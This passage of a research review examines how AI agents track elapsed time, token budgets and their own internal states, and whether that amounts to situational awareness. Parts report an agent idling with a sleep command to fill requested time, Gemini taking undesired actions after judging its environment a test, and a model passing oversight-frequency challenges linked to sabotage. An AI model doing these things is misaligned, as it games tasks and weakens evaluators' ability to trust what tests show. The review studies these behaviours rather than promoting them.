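Software can also give a model the elapsed time without writing it in the text. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, added such a signal to Qwen2.5 3B. They converted the elapsed seconds into 31 numbers, made up of 15 pairs of sine and cosine waves at different speeds and one logarithm. At 35 points in the network, these numbers then changed the residual stream:

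new state = old state + gate × (scale × old state + shift)

The scale and shift depend on the elapsed time, and the gate controls how strongly they act. The gate starts at zero, so the signal has no effect at first. Training then adjusts the gate, the scale, the shift and a small set of added weights, while the original model stays fixed.

The model had to use both the text and the hidden time to choose an action. For example, if stored data is valid for 10 minutes according to the text, the model should reuse it after 5 minutes and refresh it after 15. With the correct signal, the model chose correctly 93% of the time. Accuracy fell to 55% when the researchers set the signal to zero and to 33% when they swapped in the time from another example.

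The swapped times provide strong evidence that the model uses the signal. When the false time called for a different action and that action was among the choices, the model picked it about 90% of the time, so it was not simply confused by an unfamiliar state. But it did not apply what it had learned to every kind of problem. In training, it saw usage limits that reset after a certain time only in combination with other conditions. When such a limit appeared alone, the model was right 51% of the time.

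Written timestamps worked better once the model had learned to use them. A version trained with the time in the prompt reached 99%, while the untrained model scored 37% with or without a timestamp. A hidden signal may still be useful where other people can edit the prompt, because adding false times to the text doesn't change it. In both cases an external clock measures the time, and Siavoshian and colleagues do not claim that the model tracks it independently.

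### The newest agents and their clocks

Current agents can usually check a clock themselves. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how well three of them manage their time on 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects. All three could use a clock while they worked. The researchers asked each agent to work on a task for a specified period, from about a minute to 60 hours. In separate tests, the agents had to predict how long a task would take or estimate afterwards how long it had taken.

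The table gives typical errors as factors. A factor of 2 means the time was typically twice or half what it should have been.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error in working for the requested time | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
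| Typical error in predicting the time needed | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

Fable ran over when asked to work for a short time and stopped early when asked to work for a long time. This resembles Vierordt's law, the finding that people tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko offer a simpler explanation, that Fable mostly works for as long as the task needs, regardless of the time requested. The requested time had much more effect on open-ended tasks, where there was always something left to improve.

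The difference between Fable and Astra remained when the researchers ran each model in the other company's agent software, so it comes mainly from the models. It probably has more to do with how they use a clock than with any internal sense of time. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable thought for 10 minutes before it first checked the time. Its stated reason for checking was to keep to the 75 seconds. It answered after 15 minutes. Fable seems to count from when it first checks the clock, leaving out the thinking it did before then.

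An agent can finish on time without using the time well. The researchers could classify what Astra was doing near the end of 158 runs. In 14 of them, it had apparently finished and then ran a sleep command until the time was up. In another 74, it was rechecking earlier work. Astra worked about 12 times longer when given the longest requested time for a task than when given the shortest, but its score improved on only 23% of tasks.

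Astra kept time well but was not good at predicting how long it would need. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, while the median task took Fable 13 minutes, Astra 10 and Sol 6. People, by contrast, more often underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a tendency known as the planning fallacy.

The agents were much better at estimating how long a finished task had taken, because their transcripts usually contained timestamps and the durations of tool calls. Sol's estimates were typically off by 7%. Without these cues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to a factor of about 2.6. Astra often gave no number until asked again.

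The missing timestamps may not explain all of this increase, because the researchers also removed the models' private reasoning. Agents spend most of their time on an exam question reasoning, so without that text they had little from which to estimate the duration. When the researchers left out the exam questions, the typical errors fell to factors of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. On longer tasks, the visible steps may have given the agents a rough measure of time. In an earlier test with Claude Code, the number of visible events in a transcript correlated at 0.91 with the running time.

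## When tracking a quantity amounts to situational awareness

An agent that checks a clock and finishes on time has used information about its own circumstances. Researchers count this use as part of situational awareness, but most of their definitions require more than good timekeeping.

### Definitions and tests

Under the strict definition in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), a situationally aware model knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it. It can also recognise which of those stages it is in, and it knows that these facts apply to itself. The paper calls this last requirement self-locating knowledge. If Brad Pitt lost his memory, he could read that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine but not take it, because he wouldn't know that he was Brad Pitt.

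Token limits raise the same problem. A model may have learned in training that a certain model has a window of 200,000 tokens, but this helps only if it can identify itself as that model. Berglund and colleagues tested a simple version of this skill by training GPT-3 and LLaMA models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, without including any sample answers. When a prompt later asked for Pangolin's reply, the models could answer in German only if the training had included many paraphrases of each description, and larger models did better.

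*Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) summarises a looser definition that Laine and colleagues proposed in 2024. This definition requires a model to know facts about itself, draw inferences about its situation and act on them. It fits budget tracking better, since a model could know how many tokens it has left without knowing how anyone trained it. Laine and colleagues' benchmark, the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), has over 13,000 questions in seven categories.

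High SAD scores are hard to interpret. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted. Models may recognise public benchmarks from memory or repeat learned phrases about themselves, and SAD scores correlate moderately with general ability.

Accuracy also depends on how the questions are worded. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that rewriting the prompts of one SAD task, about the difference between testing and real use, lowered models' accuracy to below chance. A probe trained only on the original prompts still classified the rewritten ones almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.98). The models may have had the information and failed to use it, but the probe could also have relied on details that the rewriting left unchanged.

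Some of Google DeepMind's situational awareness tests concern limits directly. The company argues that a model would need basic situational awareness, along with great stealth, to sabotage code or research. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the model solved three of 11 situational awareness challenges. Three months later, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a success rate of almost 100% on three challenges that no other model had solved consistently: "max tokens", "context size mod" and "oversight frequency". The newer model's results on the other challenges were inconsistent, so it stayed below the company's alert threshold.

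The model card doesn't explain how Gemini solved these challenges. An agent might find its token limit in a configuration file, for example. That would be a good sign of situational awareness, but it wouldn't show whether the agent has an internal estimate.

### From an encoded quantity to awareness

Suppose someone says that an agent is aware of its remaining budget. A reasonable argument for this has four premises:

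1. The agent's internal state encodes the budget.
2. Its behaviour depends on that state.
3. It can report the budget, or plan with it, in tasks unlike those in its training.
4. Its estimate matches the actual deployment.

Each premise holds in some cases and fails in others.

*Encoding.* A probe on Llama-3.1-8B's internal state predicted how much of the model's answer remained with half the error of a constant guess, so the state contains information about the remaining length. A model's state cannot encode a cap if operators never mention it and it has left no trace in training or in the text.

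Agents don't always use a quantity that is available to them. *ContextBudget* (2026) describes a search agent trained to manage its own context. In one set of examples, it kept its notes in full with about 46% of the budget left, merged the older ones at 31%, and compressed everything at 29%. By contrast, *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents that kept querying a source that never helped. The researchers wrote a running count of the useless results into the context at every step, but the agents didn't use that count to decide when to stop.

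In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents bid credits against each other for time to run their work. Agents with less time left bid more aggressively at first, to secure an early slot. In later rounds they bid less and asked for less time than the others, apparently because they had worked out that they could no longer finish. These agents used a quantity to plan, though in an unusual setting. Llama 3.2 1B fails at the much simpler task of reporting a count when it answers "8" for ten apples, even though a probe can recover the right number.

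GPT-5.6 Sol estimated how long a finished task had taken to within about 7%, as long as the transcript had timestamps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how much context it had left.

These cases involve different models and different quantities, so their evidence can't be combined. Showing that a model is aware of its budget requires all four premises to hold for that model and that budget. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku probably comes closest to meeting all four. The model encodes the count fairly accurately and uses it to break lines, and there is some evidence that the count affects what the model says about line lengths. But line length is a fact about a document, so Haiku could track it perfectly without being aware of its own situation.

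### Why not a thermostat?

A thermostat also tracks a quantity, but hardly anyone would call it aware of the room. In older ones, a metal strip bends as the room warms and switches off the heating. Many newer ones encode the temperature, use it to control the heating and display it, usually correctly.

The usual reply is that a thermostat can use the temperature in only one way, whereas an aware system can use its information in many. An agent that detects it has 20,000 tokens left might drop an appendix, warn the user, request a larger budget or hand part of the work to another agent. But a home automation system can also use the temperature for a dozen purposes, and an engineer had to set up each one. The premise about reporting and planning therefore specifies tasks unlike those in training.

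Flexibility comes in degrees, so it doesn't give a sharp boundary. The countdown heads in Llama 3.1 70B are more flexible than a thermostat because they work for both sentences of a requested length and random strings, but in both cases they count down to an end. The model that received elapsed time as a hidden signal was less flexible, since it performed poorly when a usage limit appeared on its own.

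Language models have so far behaved most flexibly when software writes the number into the text, as with a countdown or a timestamp. Relying on these numbers doesn't rule out awareness, since people also rely on clocks and fuel gauges. There is much less evidence that models use internal estimates flexibly, so decoding a quantity from a model's state adds little to the case for awareness.

Unlike a thermostat, an agent also needs self-locating knowledge, meaning it has to know that the 20,000 tokens are its own. Researchers could test this by showing the agent two countdowns, one for its own budget and one for a second agent's, and changing them independently. If it hurried when the other agent's budget ran low, it would just be reacting to a small number.

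### Can models report their internal states?

A model can be aware of its budget without introspection, for instance by reading a notice. But if it has only an internal estimate, then reporting that estimate requires some access to its own state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four criteria for a report of this kind:

- It must be accurate.
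- It must depend causally on the state it describes.
- That influence must be internal, so the model can't simply infer the state from what it has already written.
- The model must represent the fact that it is in this state, and not merely turn the state into words.

A model that looks back over its answer and guesses "about 2,000 tokens" would fail the third criterion, even if the guess were right.

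Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested Claude models by injecting concepts. In one example, he recorded the activity that text in capital letters produces, subtracted the activity for a control text, and added the difference to the model's state during an unrelated conversation. Asked whether it noticed an injected thought, Claude Opus 4.1 said it did and linked it to loudness or shouting. It said so before it had written anything that could have revealed the injection. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they raised almost no false alarms.

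Another of Lindsey's experiments shows a model drawing on its earlier states. He put the word "bread" into Claude's answer, where it made no sense. When asked about the word, Claude called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intentional.

Lindsey says that models still usually fail and that he did not directly show that they meet the fourth criterion. Some researchers doubt that introspection is needed to explain the results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes the objection that a model may only detect that something is abnormal, because models can't reliably tell a change to their internal state from a change to their input.

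*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of these tests may require little of a model. The researchers gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public training checkpoints, nine numbered sentences. They disturbed the model's internal state at one sentence and asked it which one. The table compares the model's answers with those of a linear probe that read its state just before it answered. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

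| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A probe could therefore read the information easily long before the model could report it. Even when the model had random weights, the probe scored 37.2%, so a disturbance leaves a trace that doesn't depend on training. The model may need only access to that trace to answer correctly. The result also varies with the set-up. Disturbing the finished model at layer 6 instead of layer 0 cut its accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%, and Rubin and colleagues chose the layer 0 setting after seeing which worked best.

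A state can also affect behaviour and still go unreported. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that changed what a model did and could still be decoded where the model formed its answer. Before the model was trained to name the state, its reports hardly differed from those in control conditions, exceeding them by at most 2.2 percentage points. After training, it could name the state without error. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), models usually denied that an injection had occurred, although the probabilities they assigned to possible answers showed that they had detected it. A model's self-reports can therefore understate what it has detected.

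Training can improve such reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work in which light training raised the detection of injections to as much as 95.5%. But a model may learn to give the right answer without using the internal state it is supposed to report. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training on examples led to this, and that changing the internal state during training reduced it. A model trained to report its token count might likewise learn that summaries tend to be short and essays long, and give answers that look good on average without depending on any count.

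Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to answer questions about their own internals that have definite answers. Many current models send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. One question was which expert a given layer had ranked highest for the word "cat". The text doesn't contain the answer, and one of the models has 256 experts per layer. Models learned to answer many of these questions, including some about their own earlier replies. When two experts were almost tied, the models could name both but could only guess which had ranked higher.

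This training changed little else. On SAD, Geiping's models claimed human attributes less often and did slightly better on introspection and on recognising when they were being tested. So learning to report one kind of internal fact doesn't seem to bring much general situational awareness. The same method could be tried for training models to report the number of tokens so far, which also has an exact answer.

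It would be hard to show that a model's correct report of its token count came from an internal count, because anyone with the transcript can estimate its length. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a similar case involving sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model can correctly identify its own temperature, but another model can do so equally well from the same text. A convincing test would have to change the internal count without changing the text.

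### Forecasts of effort and success

An agent needs to know how many tokens a task will use as well as how many it has used so far. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to forecast their token use on 500 real software problems, after letting them inspect the code and run commands. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation in actual use. All eight models tended to guess too low.

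Part of the forecasting error is unavoidable because token use varies between runs. Across four runs on the same problem, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task, while GPT-5.2's forecast used less than 6% as many tokens as its task and was about as accurate as those of most other models.

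Forecasts of duration are no better. The table adds the correlations that Garikaparthi found to the typical errors.

| Forecast | Correlation with actual figure | Typical forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, eight models | 0.39 at best | Too low |
| Seconds, GPT-5 | 0.55 | 6.1 times the actual time |
| Seconds, GPT-4o | 0.35 | 3.6 times |
| Seconds, Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.78 times |
| Seconds, OLMo3-7B | −0.06 | 0.55 times |

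Forecasts can be useless even when their average error is small. Qwen's typical guess was the closest to the truth, but its guesses barely distinguished long tasks from short ones. OLMo typically guessed 1.8 times the actual time for easy tasks and 0.4 times for very hard ones, as happens when guesses vary less than the actual times. More recent agents' estimates are still off by a factor of about three.

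GPT-5's forecasts were too high in seconds and too low in tokens. If it had derived both from one internal estimate of effort, we would expect the errors to be in the same direction, unless it also badly underestimated its own speed. But the tasks were different, so this is only weak evidence that the two forecasts have separate sources. Garikaparthi attributes the long time forecasts to models having learned from text how long such work takes people.

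Models also overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had just finished a set of tasks estimated its chance of success at 77% on average, but it had succeeded in only 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work tended to give the most realistic estimates. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found overconfidence in every model they tested, and in several it grew worse as a task went on. Most of the models could still tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. They chose which tasks to attempt roughly rationally given their estimates, so their poor choices came from errors in the estimates.

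Being good at a task doesn't guarantee good budget forecasts. When Lin and colleagues compared five models, task success correlated only at about 0.35 with the quality of the models' budget estimates. On a search task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76% against 71%), but its predicted ranges contained the true figure less often (23% against 37%).

### Stopping early and running over

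A model may stop too soon if it underestimates how much room it has left, or be cut off if it overestimates. Both happen, but misjudged limits explain only some cases.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that agents chose to stop early in 65.6% of runs on AutoLab, a set of long tasks. In those runs, they had used a median of 32% of the budget. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped at 21%, while some other models used the whole budget. Agents were most likely to stop soon after an improvement, when they had something to submit. This looks more like treating the task as finished than trying to avoid running out of budget.

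In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents could check their tokens, computing budget and remaining time at any point. Both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The researchers suspect that agents don't know how much they can achieve in a few hours. If so, the agents could see their limits but failed to forecast what they could do within them.

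The best evidence on overruns comes from *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which gave agents 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products. The software cut off 21 runs at the limit. When the researchers repeated those runs with the same stated budget but no enforcement, some agents did much better, so poor budget tracking had kept them from a good result. Others still did badly with unlimited tokens, and some weak runs had never reached the limit. In the negotiation experiments, where agents often missed the deadline without a clock, a visible countdown helped them complete many of the deals they would have missed, but far from all.

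### Short tests and long use

If a model's behaviour depends on its estimate of its budget, a short test may not reveal how it behaves in a long deployment. Berglund and colleagues worry about a model that recognises a safety test and behaves well until the test is over. A budget could produce a similar difference between testing and deployment without any deception. An agent might be careful when it has plenty of budget left and careless when it is running out, or it might do no harm in a ten-step test but find an opportunity to do so at the thousandth step of a deployment.

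Clear evidence shows that stated budgets change behaviour. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, agents with a limit of eight actions typically answered at the eighth. When the researchers doubled the limit, the agents answered at the sixteenth and made about twice as many calls to a failing source, without succeeding more often. A test with only the lower limit would have shown about half as many wasted calls. The bidding agents in *SCARCE* also changed strategy depending on how much time they had left.

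Neither study measured safety. Even if a small budget led a model to suspect a test, it is unclear whether its safety results would improve or worsen. *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports that Gemini sometimes took undesired actions after reasoning that its environment was artificial. In some cases that reasoning made such actions more frequent, typically because the model treated the situation as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences.

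No published experiment seems to have compared how the same model behaves in a short test and in long use while changing only the budget. The test suggested for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers would count shortcuts in the same half-finished task under different stated budgets, would fill part of this gap. Researchers would also need to vary the length of the preceding transcript separately, because a long transcript could change the model's behavior even if the stated budget had no effect.
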